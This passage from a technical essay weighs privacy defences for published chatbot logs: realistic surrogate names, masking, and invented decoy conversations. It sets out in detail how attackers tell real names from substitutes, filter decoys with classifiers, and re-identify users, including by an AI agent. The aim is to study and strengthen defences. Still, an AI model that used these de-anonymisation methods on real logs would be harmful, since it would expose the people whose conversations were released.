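A safer option is to have a model write new replies to the noisy messages. These replies would reveal nothing more about the user, because the model would not see the original messages. But real users did not receive the new replies, so researchers could not use them to study how the chatbot had behaved.

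Differences in length also make the protection uneven. Meisenbacher and colleagues usually gave every text in a collection the same total budget and divided it by the number of words, which they point out protects long texts strictly and short ones weakly. At the strictest setting for SanText, their total for Yelp reviews was 208, or about 1 per word for an average review. With the same total, a chat with 45 words from the user would get 4.6 per word and be close to readable, while one with 2,000 words would get 0.1 per word and be reduced to noise.

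A fixed budget per word would avoid this difference, but the total would then grow with every message. The publisher can stop repeated mentions from adding up by choosing one replacement for each sensitive word and using it throughout the conversation, in both the user's messages and the replies. For names, this amounts to giving each person a surrogate.

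## Telling real names from substituted ones

Every program that replaces names misses some. *Hiding in plain sight* (Carrell, Malin and colleagues, 2013) proposed using the substituted names to conceal the missed ones. The paper dealt with clinical notes, but the idea applies to any text. Suppose a user writes that Dev will cover for Maria Keller at work, and the program misses "Dev". If the publisher masks names, the release reads "Dev will cover for [NAME]", and anyone can see that Dev is real. If the publisher substitutes a false name instead, the release reads "Dev will cover for Joan Pryce", and Dev could also be a substitute.

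In a pilot study, three trained readers went through 31 oncology notes and 50 family practice notes and failed to notice about 90% of the real identifiers left in them. Good software at the time found 94 to 98% of identifiers. If readers notice only a tenth of the rest, 99.4 to 99.8% of all identifiers stay hidden. In a later test by several of the same researchers, four people looking specifically for leaked identifiers did better, finding 27% of them on average, although nearly two-thirds of their guesses were wrong.

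### The odds that a name is real

The attacker here wants to find a few real names among many false ones, whereas in the social graphs the attacker wanted to find fake links and delete them. Suppose a log contains one million names, and the software finds 98% of them and replaces them with surrogates. The release then contains 20,000 real names and 980,000 surrogates, so the odds that any given name is real are 1 to 49. By the odds rule, a clue makes a name more likely real than false only if it is more than 49 times as common among real names as among surrogates. If the software used masks instead, the attacker would know that every remaining name was real.

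On the other hand, an attacker looking for real names can tolerate more mistakes than one removing fake friendships from a social graph. Deleting a real friendship damages the graph, whereas mistaking a surrogate for a real name only wastes the time spent checking it, and the attacker may need only one correct name.

### Copying the detector

In 2019, several of the same researchers tested an attack that works even if every surrogate is an ordinary name. In their scenario, a health care provider had shared 800 outpatient notes after a trained program found the identifiers and a second step replaced them. The attacker, who had only the released notes, marked everything that looked like an identifier in half of them and trained a new program on that half.

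Nearly all of those identifiers were surrogates, each replacing text that the provider's program had flagged. The new program therefore learned to find identifiers in the same kinds of places and tended to miss the same kinds of identifiers. The attacker ran the new program on the other notes and searched by hand for identifiers it had missed.

The attacker picked out 211 of 310 leaked identifiers (68%) but also 191 surrogates, for a precision of 52%. If surrogates had outnumbered real identifiers by 49 to 1, as in the example above, this clue would have a likelihood ratio of about 54, just above the 49 needed for a picked name to be more likely real than not. On the log with a million names, an equally good attack would pick out about 13,600 real names and 12,300 surrogates. Labelling half of such a log by hand is impractical, but a language model could now do most of it.

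Training on the release probably makes the attack strong, because ready-made detectors share fewer blind spots. Bao, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Surrogate Substitution Preserves PHI Detectability*, ran 11 detectors on texts in which a commercial product had replaced some of the identifiers. In the original texts, the detectors found 79% of the names that the product replaced and 72% of those it left alone. They were therefore only about 1.3 times as likely to miss a name the product had missed as one it had replaced. The gap was much wider for dates, at 84% and 43%.

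A publisher can run the attack itself before releasing the data. *Scalable Iterative Classification for Sanitizing Large-Scale Datasets* (Li, Vorobeychik and colleagues, 2016) automates this for publishers who delete identifiers. The publisher trains a classifier, removes whatever it flags, trains another on the remaining text, and repeats this until a new classifier would no longer help an attacker much. On five text collections, this took at most five rounds, kept more than 93% of the data, and left almost nothing for the classifier to find.

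A publisher who uses surrogates could do something similar, and would have an advantage over the attacker because the publisher knows which names are invented. Of the 402 identifiers that the attacker suspected in the 2019 test, the publisher could dismiss 191 and replace the other 211. This defence assumes that the attacker uses the same kind of classifier as the publisher, but a log stays public for years while classifiers keep improving.

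### One false name or several

Giving each person one surrogate keeps a reader from combining evidence across repeated mentions, but it makes a real name missed during replacement easier to notice. *BRATsynthetic* (Osborne, O'Leary and colleagues, 2022) compared three policies. The consistent policy uses the same false name every time, and the random policy picks a new one at each mention. The Markov policy starts with a random name, then at each later mention keeps the previous name or picks a new one, with equal probability.

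In their example, a note mentions a patient called Sandy seven times and the software misses one of the mentions.

| Policy | Names in the released note |
|---|---|
| Consistent | Sandy, Sara, Sara, Sara, Sara, Sara, Sara |
| Random | Sandy, Kim, Nisha, Cathy, Maria, Hannah, Lin |
| Markov | Sandy, Sara, Sara, Ann, Maria, Maria, Maria |

A patient who is Sara six times and Sandy once is presumably Sandy. The random policy hides a single Sandy, but two would stand out because the false names hardly ever repeat. Under the Markov policy repeats are normal, so even three Sandys would blend in. (The software also scatters the repeated names through the note, since a real name would be easy to spot if it interrupted a run of Marias.)

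Osborne and colleagues count a leak under the random and Markov policies when the real name appears more often than the most repeated false name. Under the consistent policy, any missed mention counts as a leak. They applied these rules to simulated errors in 3,617 hospital documents. When the software missed 0.1% of identifiers, 27.1% of the documents leaked under the consistent policy and 0.1% under the Markov policy. When it missed 5%, those shares rose to 94.2% and 57.7%.

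These documents contained an average of 389 identifiers that could each expose a patient, far more than most conversations would contain. *A Markov Chain Replacement Strategy for Surrogate Identifiers* (Osborne, Trotter and colleagues, 2025) also cites a test in *Handling Name Errors of a BERT-Based De-Identification System* (Simancek and Vydiswaran, 2024), which used 400 real discharge summaries. In that test, the average rate of leaked names was 13.1% with random replacement and 3.8% with Markov replacement.

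The counting rule makes the Markov policy look better than it is, because a name that doesn't count as a leak can still be guessed. In the example, the random policy leaves seven different names to choose from and the Markov policy leaves four, so an attacker guessing blindly would be right one time in seven under the random policy and one time in four under the Markov policy.

Changing names also fails when an attacker can link several documents about the same person, because any real name the software misses stays the same across documents while the false names change. Suppose each document mentions the person seven times, and the software misses 2% of mentions and picks false names at random from a list of 1,000. A name that appears in two of the documents then has about a 27% chance of being real, and one that appears in three has about an 88% chance. Osborne and colleagues replace names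 separately in each document. If a publisher did the same to a chat log that kept hashed addresses, as WildChat does, an attacker could compare all of a user's conversations to find the real name.

Names that change between messages would also spoil some research on chat logs. If a user's sister is Joan in one message and Ruth in the next, a chatbot that answered well may appear to have confused two people. Osborne and colleagues found that modern models extracted information from clinical notes about equally well under all three policies, but they weren't studying how one party to a conversation behaves.

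### Matching names by frequency

If every person called Müller becomes Pryce throughout a release, Pryce appears as often as Müller did. An attacker could then rank the false names by frequency, rank real names from a public list the same way, and match the two rankings. Maier, Hinrichs-Mayer and colleagues (2026), in *The Text Beside the Image*, tried this on German clinical letters, court judgments, the Enron emails, and a collection of news and other texts. The attack recovered none of the replaced names. Even with the true name frequencies of each collection, which no real attacker would have, it matched at most one person per collection.

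This is probably because most names occur only a few times, so many tie in frequency. Another obstacle in the emails was that people write the same name in different ways, and the software often gave one person several surrogates. The attack did get some names right, but only ones that the detectors had missed and the release had left in clear text.

Name frequencies are more useful for telling real names from false ones. Osborne and colleagues take their surrogates from Faker, a free program that generates fake personal details, and warn that an attacker can obtain the same lists. For the log with a million names, the table compares using 1,000 equally common surrogates with drawing surrogates in proportion to the frequencies of the real names.

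| Surname | Real copies left in the release | False copies from the list | Chance that a copy is real, with the list | Same chance, with realistic frequencies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On the list, 0.5% of real mentions | 100 | 980 | 9% | 2% |
| On the list, 0.1% of real mentions | 20 | 980 | 2% | 2% |
| Not on the list, 0.01% of real mentions | 2 | 0 | 100% | 2% |

A short public list therefore gives no protection to people with rare names, who are also the easiest to identify from a name alone. Osborne and colleagues plan to let publishers supply private lists. That would help, but an attacker could still work out much of a private list by noting which names appear suspiciously often in the release.

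### Whether software treats surrogates like real names

Bao and colleagues measured whether detectors find surrogates as often as the original identifiers. They work for Custodian Labs, which makes the product they tested. Across seven collections and 5,273 replaced identifiers, the 11 detectors found 75.9% of the originals and 74.7% of the surrogates. Names and other details from Faker were slightly easier to find than real ones. Presidio, for example, found 78.9% of the Faker values and 75.9% of the originals.

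Differences this small are nearly useless to an attacker facing odds of 1 to 49. But equal detection rates don't prove that real and substituted names are indistinguishable. A program built to find names should find both "Maria Keller" and "Joan Pryce", and Bao and colleagues did not test whether a different program could distinguish real names from substituted ones.

They also checked 197 surrogates by hand and agreed that 23% were defective. Some were cut short or contradicted the text, and others were partly crossed out with the letter x. If an attacker could set aside 23% of the surrogates in the million-name log, the chance that a remaining name is real would rise only from 1 in 50 to about 1 in 39. The product crossed out three-quarters of the email addresses, so if it had found 98% of them, an intact one would have about a 7% chance of being real. If it had crossed out every address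 it found, any intact one would be real.

A more basic problem is that the product replaced only 78% of the labelled identifiers in a set of English clinical queries, and 52% in Spanish case reports. Some of those it left in place were details such as the patient's sex, but substitutes can't conceal real identifiers that make up a large share of the total.

Surrogates can mislead a language model, which is one advantage over masks that doesn't depend on missed names. Maier and colleagues gave a model a passage with one person marked and asked it to choose the right name from ten. On court judgments, it was right 99.5% of the time with the original text, 34% with masks and 11% with surrogates. Guessing would give 10%. The researchers suggest that the model had memorised some of these public judgments, and that the false name steered it away from the true one.

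An attacker can remove this advantage by replacing every name with a mask, which doesn't require telling real names from false ones. Telling the model about the scheme also produced a small improvement, from 11% to 16.5%. Osborne and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which GPT-3 tried to identify celebrities from short descriptions. After consistent replacement, it identified none of them with the original prompt, but 69% once the researchers reworded it.

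### Clues in a conversation

A believable surrogate name can still clash with the text around it, and the clashing detail often reveals the original. The table shows how this might happen in a longer version of the chemotherapy conversation.

| Original | Surrogate | Clue elsewhere in the conversation | What the attacker learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leeds | Hull | The user asks about buses from Headingley, a district of Leeds | The real city |
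| Maria Keller | Joan Pryce | An email address begins "mkeller", or an error message contains the folder /home/mkeller | The surname and an initial |
| Keller | Pryce | The assistant mentions that the surname is German for "cellar" | The surname |
| Tuesday 4 March | Tuesday 19 May | The timestamp gives the year, and 19 May was not a Tuesday | That the date is false |

Code is especially hard to alter safely. A surname may be part of a folder name, a username and a function name. If the software changes only one of them, the mismatch is obvious. Changing all of them may stop the code from running, and a researcher may blame the chatbot for the failure.

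The nine digits of a US bank routing number must satisfy a checksum, a fixed calculation used to catch typing errors. Only about one in ten random nine-digit numbers does. If a publisher invents routing numbers without regard to the checksum, an attacker can discard the roughly nine-tenths of them that fail. If there were 49 invented numbers for each real one, about five would remain.

Publishers may also leave true details beside false ones on purpose. *SurrogateShield* (Jathanna, 2026) describes a program that runs on the user's device, replaces personal details before a message goes to the chatbot, and restores them in the reply. It keeps place names that are only the topic of a question, such as Wyoming in a question about the state's tax benefits. When a user gives an address and asks for a nearby restaurant, the program normally changes the house number by two to eight and keeps the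 street name, because a false location would make the answer useless. A log of such messages could contain a false home town in one turn and the user's real street in the next.

Jathanna asked Claude to recover the originals from 100 queries treated this way, and it recovered none. It recovered 1.5% of the values from masked versions. A full conversation would give an attacker many more details to compare, including the chatbot's replies and anything the user pasted in.

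Publishers could avoid such contradictions by choosing surrogates that fit the surrounding text. *Fill in the Blanks* tests whether language models small enough to run locally can suggest suitable ones from a short passage. A short passage may not be enough for a chat log, since the detail that contradicts a surrogate can be twenty messages away. The publisher would need to check the whole conversation, and ideally all of that user's conversations together.

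Missed names are also likely to be common in chat logs, because people type informally and in many languages. Maier and colleagues combined 13 detectors and found 99% of the words in people's names in the Enron emails, but they also flagged 38% of the other words, which would make the text almost useless for research. In the collection of news and other texts, the same detectors found 99% of the words in names in English, 93% in Chinese and 88% in Arabic. If substituted names keep the original language, roughly one in eight of the words in Arabic names in a release would be real, compared with fewer than one in a hundred in English. The release could therefore leave Arabic speakers much more exposed than English speakers.

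### Which logs use surrogates

Surrogates are an established method for medical text, and Bao and colleagues name two well-known research collections whose publishers used them. But none of the five public chat log releases described earlier is known to use realistic false names, and Jathanna says placeholders are also the prevailing way to protect live prompts. The real names that the software missed in these logs are therefore not hidden among false ones.

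Publishers could switch to surrogates without much new software, since Presidio can insert replacement names as well as placeholders. But reissuing an existing log with surrogates would do little to protect the people already in it. Anyone who had kept the masked version could compare the two, and every name that appeared in both would be one the software had missed.

Surrogates can also enter a log without the publisher's knowledge. If a user runs a program like SurrogateShield, the chatbot company receives and stores only the false details, and the list that links them to the real ones stays on the user's device. If the company later published its logs, it would release surrogates that it could not identify with certainty.

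## Finding invented conversations among real ones

Surrogates change details inside a real conversation, whereas injected records are invented conversations added among the real ones, which stay unchanged. Injected records are therefore the closest counterpart to the fake friendships in a social graph.

### What invented conversations hide

Invented conversations can make it harder to tell how many people asked about a subject. They can also make it harder to tell whether a particular person is in the log, because a conversation that seems to be theirs may be invented. If the log groups conversations by user, the invented ones can mix a user's real interests with interests the user never had.

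Adding invented conversations leaves the real ones in the release word for word. The message about Maria Keller's chemotherapy still contains her name, her city and her employer, so someone who knows her will recognise it however many invented conversations surround it.

Most of the evidence on this kind of protection comes from web search. TrackMeNot is a browser extension that sends made-up searches in the background so that the search company cannot tell which ones the user typed. Toubiana, Subramanian and Nissenbaum (2011), in *TrackMeNot*, explain that anonymisation tries to destroy every link between a person and their searches, while made-up searches only dilute those links. They describe two goals. The weaker is to hide which searches are real, even though the company can still see that the user is interested in, for example, cancer and football. The stronger is to put the interests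 themselves in doubt by also making up searches on other subjects.

Neither goal covers details within a search that reveal who made it. In 2006 the internet company AOL published the searches of 658,000 subscribers. *TrackMeNot-so-good-after-all* (Al-Rfou', Jannen and Patwardhan, 2012) notes that reporters identified at least one woman from the content of her searches alone. Adding made-up searches would not have removed the ones that identified her.

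An invented conversation about a sensitive subject, such as HIV or drug use, could harm a real user if it were filed under that user's code and someone believed it. Peddinti and Saxena report the same worry about TrackMeNot in *On the Privacy of Web Search Based on Query Obfuscation*. TrackMeNot's designers replied that users can choose the news feeds it draws searches from. But if a publisher keeps HIV out of the invented conversations, every conversation about HIV in the release is real.

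### Users and topics as a graph

The attack on social graphs carries over to any log that groups conversations by user. Such a log can be represented as a graph that links each user to the topics of their logged conversations. An invented conversation adds a fake link, and the attacker can score each link by how well the topic fits the user's other topics.

In this small log, the publisher has added one invented conversation, about gardening, to Cal's history.

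| User | Topics in the released log |
|---|---|
| Ana | Python, databases, Linux |
| Ben | Python, databases, Linux |
| Cal | Python, databases, gardening (invented) |
| Dee | Recipes, gardening, travel |
| Eli | Recipes, gardening, travel |
| Fay | Recipes, gardening, chemotherapy |

A simple plausibility score relies on what other people asked about. To score Linux for Ana, the attacker looks at her other topics, Python and databases. Two other people asked about Python, and one of them also asked about Linux, which gives 1/2. Databases also give 1/2, so the average is 0.5. Cal's other topics are also Python and databases, but nobody else who asked about either one asked about gardening, so gardening scores 0 for Cal.

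Sixteen of the 17 real links score between 0.42 and 1. Fay's chemotherapy link scores 0 because nobody else in the log asked about chemotherapy. The AUC is 0.97, but an attacker who deletes the two lowest-scoring links removes both the fake and the most sensitive conversation in the log.

Knowing how the publisher chose the topics helps to break the tie. Gardening accounts for three of the 17 real links and chemotherapy for one. If the publisher copies topics at random from the real log, an invented conversation is three times as likely to be about gardening as about chemotherapy, so Cal's is more likely to be the invented one. On a full-sized log, the attacker could use random walks and vectors, as on social graphs, with each walk alternating between users and topics.

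Even so, a user's other topics are weaker evidence than a person's other friends. Friends usually have friends in common, whereas someone who asks a chatbot about Python may ask about almost anything next. Many users also have too little history to compare. WildChat has fewer than two conversations per hashed address, and LMSYS-Chat-1M has no user code for grouping conversations. A publisher can also assign each invented conversation to an invented user, so that there is no history for it to contradict.

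### How well the attack works on web searches

Al-Rfou' and colleagues tried a similar attack on one person's searches at a time, without any examples of real or fake ones. TrackMeNot picked each fake search at random from a changing list of 100 to 200 terms, so its consecutive searches usually had little in common, whereas a person tends to search several times for the same thing. The researchers measured how similar each pair of searches was in meaning, sorted the searches into clusters, and labelled the largest cluster as real.

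In a set of 79 searches, the largest cluster contained five, all of them real. In a set of 131, it contained ten, also all real. The attack found only 15% and 25% of the real searches in these sets, which implies that about 43% and 31% of all the searches were real. Picking only real searches by chance would therefore be unlikely, at least in the larger set. In a set of 305, 87% of the searches the attack picked were real, but in a set of 600, only 12.5% were.

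The attack failed on the largest set because TrackMeNot had by then sent enough searches from its list to form their own clusters. A publisher could create such clusters deliberately by giving an invented interest several related conversations instead of one. Cal's log would be harder to clean if the invented conversations showed him asking about tomatoes in April, blight in July and compost in October.

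A search company has better evidence than this, because it knows what a person searched for before installing the extension. *SimAttack* (2016) describes an attack that compares each new search with that history. It scores a pair of searches by doubling the number of words they share and dividing by the total number of words in both. "Gluten free bread" and "gluten free pasta recipe" share two words out of seven, which gives 4/7, or 0.57. The closest earlier search gets half the weight in the final score, the next closest a quarter, and so on. The attack accepts a search as real if its score is above 0.5, which usually means it nearly repeats an earlier one or closely resembles several.

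The test used 100 very active AOL users. Two-thirds of each user's searches served as the history, and the researchers hid the rest among 14,880 fakes per user, which they made from news headlines, as TrackMeNot does. The attack found 36.8% of the real searches with a precision of 62.4%. An attacker who also knew which news sites supplied the headlines could generate more fakes and compare each search with both those and the user's history. This attack found 45.3% of the real searches with a precision of 87.1%. The odds rule predicts such an improvement, because the attacker now had a model of the noise as well as of the data.

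Adding more fake searches did not hide more of the real ones. The attack found the same share of real searches at one fake an hour as at 60, because each search's score depends on the user's history and not on the other searches. Only the precision changed, and it was close to 100% at one fake an hour. A shorter history protected people much more. With only 5% of the earlier searches, the attack found 12.6% of the new ones.

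Peddinti and Saxena had earlier trained standard classifiers on two months of each user's AOL searches and a week of TrackMeNot's fake searches. Across 60 users, the classifiers found 48.9% of the real searches and mistook only 0.02% of the fakes for real ones. The share of real searches found ranged from under 10% for some users to 100% for others. When trained on a different person's history, the classifiers found none of the real searches for the three users tested, evidently because they had learned one person's vocabulary rather than what human searches look like in general.

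Both experiments probably make detection look somewhat easier than it is. The real searches dated from 2006 and the fakes came from the news of later years, so a search containing a name that first made the news after 2006 could only be fake. *SimAttack* reports that 85.6% of the words in its fakes also appeared in the AOL searches, which reduces this problem but doesn't remove it.

A reader of a public chat log would also have less information than a search company, because the reader has no clean history for each user. The exception is when the publisher has released an earlier version of the log without the invented conversations. The reader can then find every invented conversation dated up to that release by comparing the two versions, without needing a detector.

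### Choosing better decoys

Another program, GooPIR, matches its fakes to the real search more carefully. It sends each search with several fakes of the same length, made of words that are about equally common. An attacker who knew nothing about the user couldn't tell which search was real. But the fakes didn't reflect the user's interests, so with one fake, the attack described above still picked the real search 60.2% of the time. In most of the remaining cases it made no choice, because neither search shared a word with the user's history. Guessing at random in those cases would raise its success rate to about 76%. With seven fakes, the attack picked the real search 50.6% of the time, compared with 12.5% for guessing.

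*Distortion Search, A Web Search Privacy Heuristic* (2025) tests how well classifiers separate real AOL searches from 390 TrackMeNot searches and from decoys made by a new method. The new decoys were harder to classify. The paper also points out that decoys that closely resemble a person's real searches may do little to disguise that person's interests. In the small log above, an invented conversation about Linux would fit Cal's history but would only confirm that Cal is a programmer.

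Decoys for AI systems need the same balance. *Network-Level Prompt and Trait Leakage in Local Research Agents* (2025) studies agents that run on a person's own computer and browse the web to answer a question. Someone watching the network can see which sites the agent visits and try to work out the question. As a defence, the system writes decoy prompts on a related subject but with a different purpose, and runs them alongside the real one. One version attributes the decoys to an imaginary user whose traits conflict with the real user's. The system shows the user only the real answer. The observer sees the sites from all the prompts mixed together.

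This observer sees only the names of the sites, whereas a reader of a chat log has far more evidence because they see every word of each decoy and of the chatbot's reply.

### Clues inside a conversation

A friendship in a social graph has no content of its own, so an attacker can judge whether it is real only from the surrounding graph. A conversation has less useful context around it but may contain thousands of words. The attacker can check how predictable those words are, whether the stated model could have written the reply, and whether the time and technical details make sense.

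Invented messages can be more predictable than real ones, the opposite of the pattern used in the graph attack. In *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation*, Kang, Wright and colleagues (2026) gave language models the beginnings of real conversations, including 1,024 each from WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M, and had them write the user's next message. For models tuned to act as assistants, the messages they wrote were much more predictable than those real users had written. For base models, which have not had this tuning, the two were about equally predictable.

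An invented conversation written by an assistant model may therefore stand out because it is too plausible. Using a base model instead would weaken this clue, but base models sometimes go off topic. Kang and colleagues suggest having a base model write several candidate messages and an assistant model choose one without editing it. This method gave the best overall accuracy and diversity in their experiments, so publishers could probably use it to produce more convincing fakes.

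The chatbot's replies may be harder to fake than the user's messages. If a record names a model from 2023 but the publisher generated the reply with a newer one, the phrasing may differ from the older model's, or the reply may mention an event after the record's date.

The best available evidence is indirect. Suh and Chang (2026), in *Dataset Signatures in Human-LLM Interactions and User Modeling*, trained a classifier to tell which of three public collections (WildChat, LMSYS-Chat-1M or ShareChat) a conversation came from. It was right 72.5% of the time from the user's messages alone and 94.2% with the replies included, compared with 33% for guessing. The collections contain replies from different models, which probably explains much of the improvement from including them.

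A publisher who can still run the original model could get genuine replies to the invented messages. Decoys sent from a user's own device also get genuine replies, along with real timestamps and browser headers. A publisher who adds conversations afterwards has to invent the timestamps and headers. If a user in WildChat always writes from Brazil with a browser set to Portuguese, a single conversation with German headers looks out of place. *Your Interests According to Google* (2016) warns that an attacker can easily filter out made-up searches whose metadata shows that a program generated them.

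The times of searches were a weak clue in Peddinti and Saxena's tests. For one user, the classifiers found up to 93% of the real searches from the words alone and 14% from the times alone. For another, the figures were 87% and 3%. Adding the times to the words never improved the results and usually made them worse.

Anonymisation can reveal that some conversations are real. Suh and Chang found name placeholders in 28% of the LMSYS-Chat-1M conversations in their sample. If a publisher masked the real conversations and then added invented ones without placeholders, every conversation with a placeholder would be real. To prevent this, the publisher would need to run the invented conversations through the same masking software, with enough false personal details in them for it to mask.

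### Classifiers that recognise simulated users

Researchers who build chatbots often test them on simulated users, and need to know how realistic those users are. They can measure this by training a classifier to separate simulated conversations from real ones. An attacker would do the same with a log that had invented conversations added to it.

In *Evaluating Customer Simulators*, Veyret, Brabant and colleagues (2026) used technical support chats between a telecommunications company's customers and its human agents. They fine-tuned small language models on 87,677 of these chats and had each model play both sides of new ones. They also tested GPT-4o mini, which they gave instructions but did not fine-tune. For each model, they trained a new classifier on equal numbers of real and simulated examples.

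In a separate test, 16 volunteers compared pairs of conversations and chose the one that seemed more authentic. The last column gives Elo ratings calculated from their 333 votes. Elo is a rating system from chess in which the gap between two ratings predicts how often one side wins.

| Source of the conversations | Classifier accuracy, whole conversation | Classifier accuracy, one customer message | Realism rating from people |
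|---|---|---|---|
| Real customers and agents | – | – | 1111 |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B, fine-tuned | 97.7% | 77.9% | 1103 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, fine-tuned | 99.8% | 80.0% | 992 |
| Gemma 3 270M, fine-tuned | 98.6% | 63.6% | 947 |
| GPT-4o mini, instructions only | 100% | 92.9% | 845 |

By the usual Elo formula, people would prefer a real conversation to one from the Qwen model only 51% of the time, but the classifier separated the two almost perfectly. A publisher therefore can't check invented conversations just by having people read them. Veyret and colleagues suggest that each simulated conversation may look plausible by itself even if the whole set differs statistically from a set of real ones.

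Conversation length explains much of the gap between the two accuracy columns. The chats had 20 turns on average, about half of them from the customer. If a classifier labels 77.9% of single messages correctly and its mistakes are independent, a majority vote over nine messages is right 97% of the time. That is close to the 97.7% for whole conversations, although the comparison is rough because those also had simulated agents. Short invented conversations should therefore be harder to detect, and many conversations in public chat logs are short.

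Veyret and colleagues also translated everything into polite English before training a simpler classifier that counts words and phrases. The translation lowered its accuracy by only about two percentage points on average, so spelling mistakes and slang cannot have been the main clue.

Software had inserted surrogates into the real chats, with some odd results. In one published example, an agent tells a customer that something depends on "your 68, chemin de Dumas", presumably because the software replaced the word "address" with an invented address. The simulators trained on the same text, so they could learn to reproduce such errors. In a release where only the real conversations contained surrogates, these errors would mark conversations as real.

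People did only slightly better in a test on Reddit discussions. In *The Collective Turing Test*, Bouleimen, De Marzo and colleagues (2025) showed 203 participants a real discussion beside an invented one of the same length and structure. The participants picked the real one 61% of the time, which corresponds to an AUC of about 0.61. They were right 66% of the time when GPT-4o had written the invented discussion and 56% when Llama 3 70B had. The most successful participants mainly mentioned style, such as a lack of humour or an overly formal tone.

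A language model without special training can do just as badly. For *ConvApparel*, Meshi, Balog and colleagues (2026) collected 4,146 conversations in which people shopped for clothes with a chatbot, and generated 3,549 more with simulated shoppers. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small model, told the two apart with 57% accuracy when given only instructions, and with 99% accuracy after fine-tuning on labelled examples. Even a simple classifier that used only single words and word pairs reached 92%.

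The labelled examples have to resemble the fakes the attacker will face. Meshi and colleagues made some of their simulated shoppers by giving a model instructions, and others by fine-tuning a model on real conversations. The table shows how well a classifier trained on one type performed on the other.

| Fakes used for training | Fakes in the test | Share of fakes caught | Share of real conversations wrongly flagged |
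|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions only | Fine-tuned | 4.1% | 1.2% |
| Fine-tuned | Instructions only | 96.4% | 0.9% |

A flag has a likelihood ratio of about 3 in the first row and 107 in the second. An attacker who does not know how the publisher made the fakes should therefore train a classifier on the most realistic ones available. The classifier trained on realistic fakes also caught the cruder ones, while the classifier trained on crude fakes missed nearly all of the more realistic ones.

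Models can also recognise some artificial conversations without seeing examples of a particular publisher's fakes. The GPT-5.2 detector described earlier recognised nearly all conventional test transcripts, but it seldom flagged replayed conversations, in which real users' messages receive new replies. Fakes made this way would be convincing, but they would expose real users' messages.

None of these experiments mixed invented conversations into a chat log and then tried to clean it. The shopping and support chats each covered a narrow subject, which probably made the differences easier to learn. The classifiers also saw roughly as many fakes as real conversations. The simulators left detectable traces, but the experiments didn't measure how many real conversations an attacker would lose when removing a few fakes from a large and varied log.

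### Traces of the training data

An attacker may be able to find some fakes without any labelled examples, if the publisher's simulator learned from a different set of conversations. Suh and Chang tested whether simulated users carry traces of their training data. They fine-tuned a separate copy of the same model on each of seven collections of chats. They then took two copies at a time, gave both the same list of things to ask about, and had each talk to the same assistant. A classifier trained only on real conversations from the two collections had to identify which copy had played the user.

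The classifier was right between 59.3% and 75.1% of the time, depending on the pair, compared with 50% for guessing. The lowest figure came from two versions of WildChat, which are hard to tell apart even when the conversations are real. The classifier was given only the user's messages, not the assistant's replies.

This test identifies where a simulator's training data came from, and does not separate real conversations from fake ones. But an attacker could adapt it if a company hid its own conversations among fakes from a simulator trained on WildChat. Using some genuine conversations from the company, the attacker could train a classifier to distinguish them from WildChat, then look for WildChat's traces in the release. At these accuracy levels, one conversation provides only weak evidence. A verdict that is 75% accurate multiplies the odds by 3, and one that is 59% accurate multiplies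 them by about 1.5.

Giving the invented conversations the same subjects and lengths as the real ones would remove little of this evidence. Suh and Chang selected real conversations from pairs of collections so that both samples had the same mix of topics, purposes, follow-up questions and lengths. The classifier's accuracy fell by only three to six percentage points and stayed between 75% and 83%. The attacker would not need much data either. On the test with three collections, cutting the training set from 40,000 conversations per collection to 400 lowered accuracy only from 72.5% to 65.3%.

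The publisher could train the simulator on the private log. The fake conversations would then have the same traces as real ones, but the simulator might repeat names or whole passages from the conversations it was supposed to protect.

### Why false alarms fall on rare conversations

A detector that flags conversations that fit poorly with a user's history makes most of its mistakes on unusual real ones. In the GooPIR test with one fake, at least 31% of the real searches shared no words with the user's history. A separate test used the same attack to identify which user had sent each search. Of the searches it failed to attribute, 74.8% shared no words with the user's earlier ones. People search for new things when their lives change, for example when they fall ill or lose a job, so the searches least like their history may be among the most private.

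Peddinti and Saxena's results weakly support the same conclusion. Their best classifiers found 39% of the real searches of people who searched only for sensitive subjects, compared with 60 to 65% for people who searched for some sensitive subjects or none. The first group had only six people, and the software that labelled searches as sensitive was right only 68% of the time. When a classifier mistakes a real search for an invented one, the mistake helps protect the person who made the search, at least against an attacker who trusts the classifier.

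Deleting unusual real conversations is a loss for safety research, and a detector's overall accuracy can conceal it. The calculator fault described earlier occurred in 35 of every 100,000 conversations. Suppose a detector wrongly deletes 1% of all real conversations but 30% of those with the fault, because they look strange. About 24 or 25 of the 35 cases remain, and the measured rate falls by nearly 30%. A researcher who knew only that the detector classified about 99% of real conversations correctly would have no reason to expect such a large error. Attempts to get round a chatbot's safeguards could be deleted for the same reason, since they often contain odd instructions or strings of symbols.

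A more capable attacker would less often mistake unusual real conversations for invented ones. Suppose that conversations about a certain rare cancer make up one in 10,000 of the real conversations but one in a million of the invented ones, because the simulator mostly writes about common subjects. A detector that measures only how typical a conversation is would flag them as fake. An attacker who compares the two rates would see that they are 100 times as common among the real conversations. The rates may be hard to estimate from a handful of examples, but if the simulator avoids unusual subjects, those subjects are clearly more common among the real conversations. Injecting invented conversations then gives the least protection to the people whose conversations are easiest to recognise.

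The publisher could instead write decoys for each rare conversation, as the defence for research agents does for each prompt. It might add four decoys to the chemotherapy message, each about a different person starting a different treatment in a different city. A stranger would then have a one-in-five chance of picking the real message, though a colleague would still recognise it.

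## Naming users without undoing the noise

A colleague can recognise the chemotherapy message among four decoys without removing any noise. Anonymised logs contain many clues like the sister, the illness and the food company. People also keep their writing habits and return to the same subjects, and few share the same combination of job, family and town.

Noise makes each fact about a user less identifying, but an attacker can compensate by using more facts, without working out which details in the log are false. Suppose a log covers 25,000 users, and the attacker knows several unrelated facts about one of them. If each fact fits 2% of users, three facts together fit only 0.2 other people on average. If noise forces the attacker to accept looser matches, so that each fact fits 10% of users, it takes five facts to narrow the search about as much.

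Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *From Weak Cues to Real Identities*, tested this kind of matching on film ratings from the Netflix Prize, an old public dataset. They copied a few ratings from one user's history, gave each a 50% chance of changing by one star, and moved the dates by up to three weeks. An AI agent then tried to find that user among 1,000. With two altered ratings, GPT-5 picked the right user 79% of the time, compared with 56 to 60% for an older method built by hand. With eight, both were right about 99% of the time, though nobody had cleaned the ratings first. The noise was in the attacker's information rather than the released data, but it causes the same kind of mismatch in either place.

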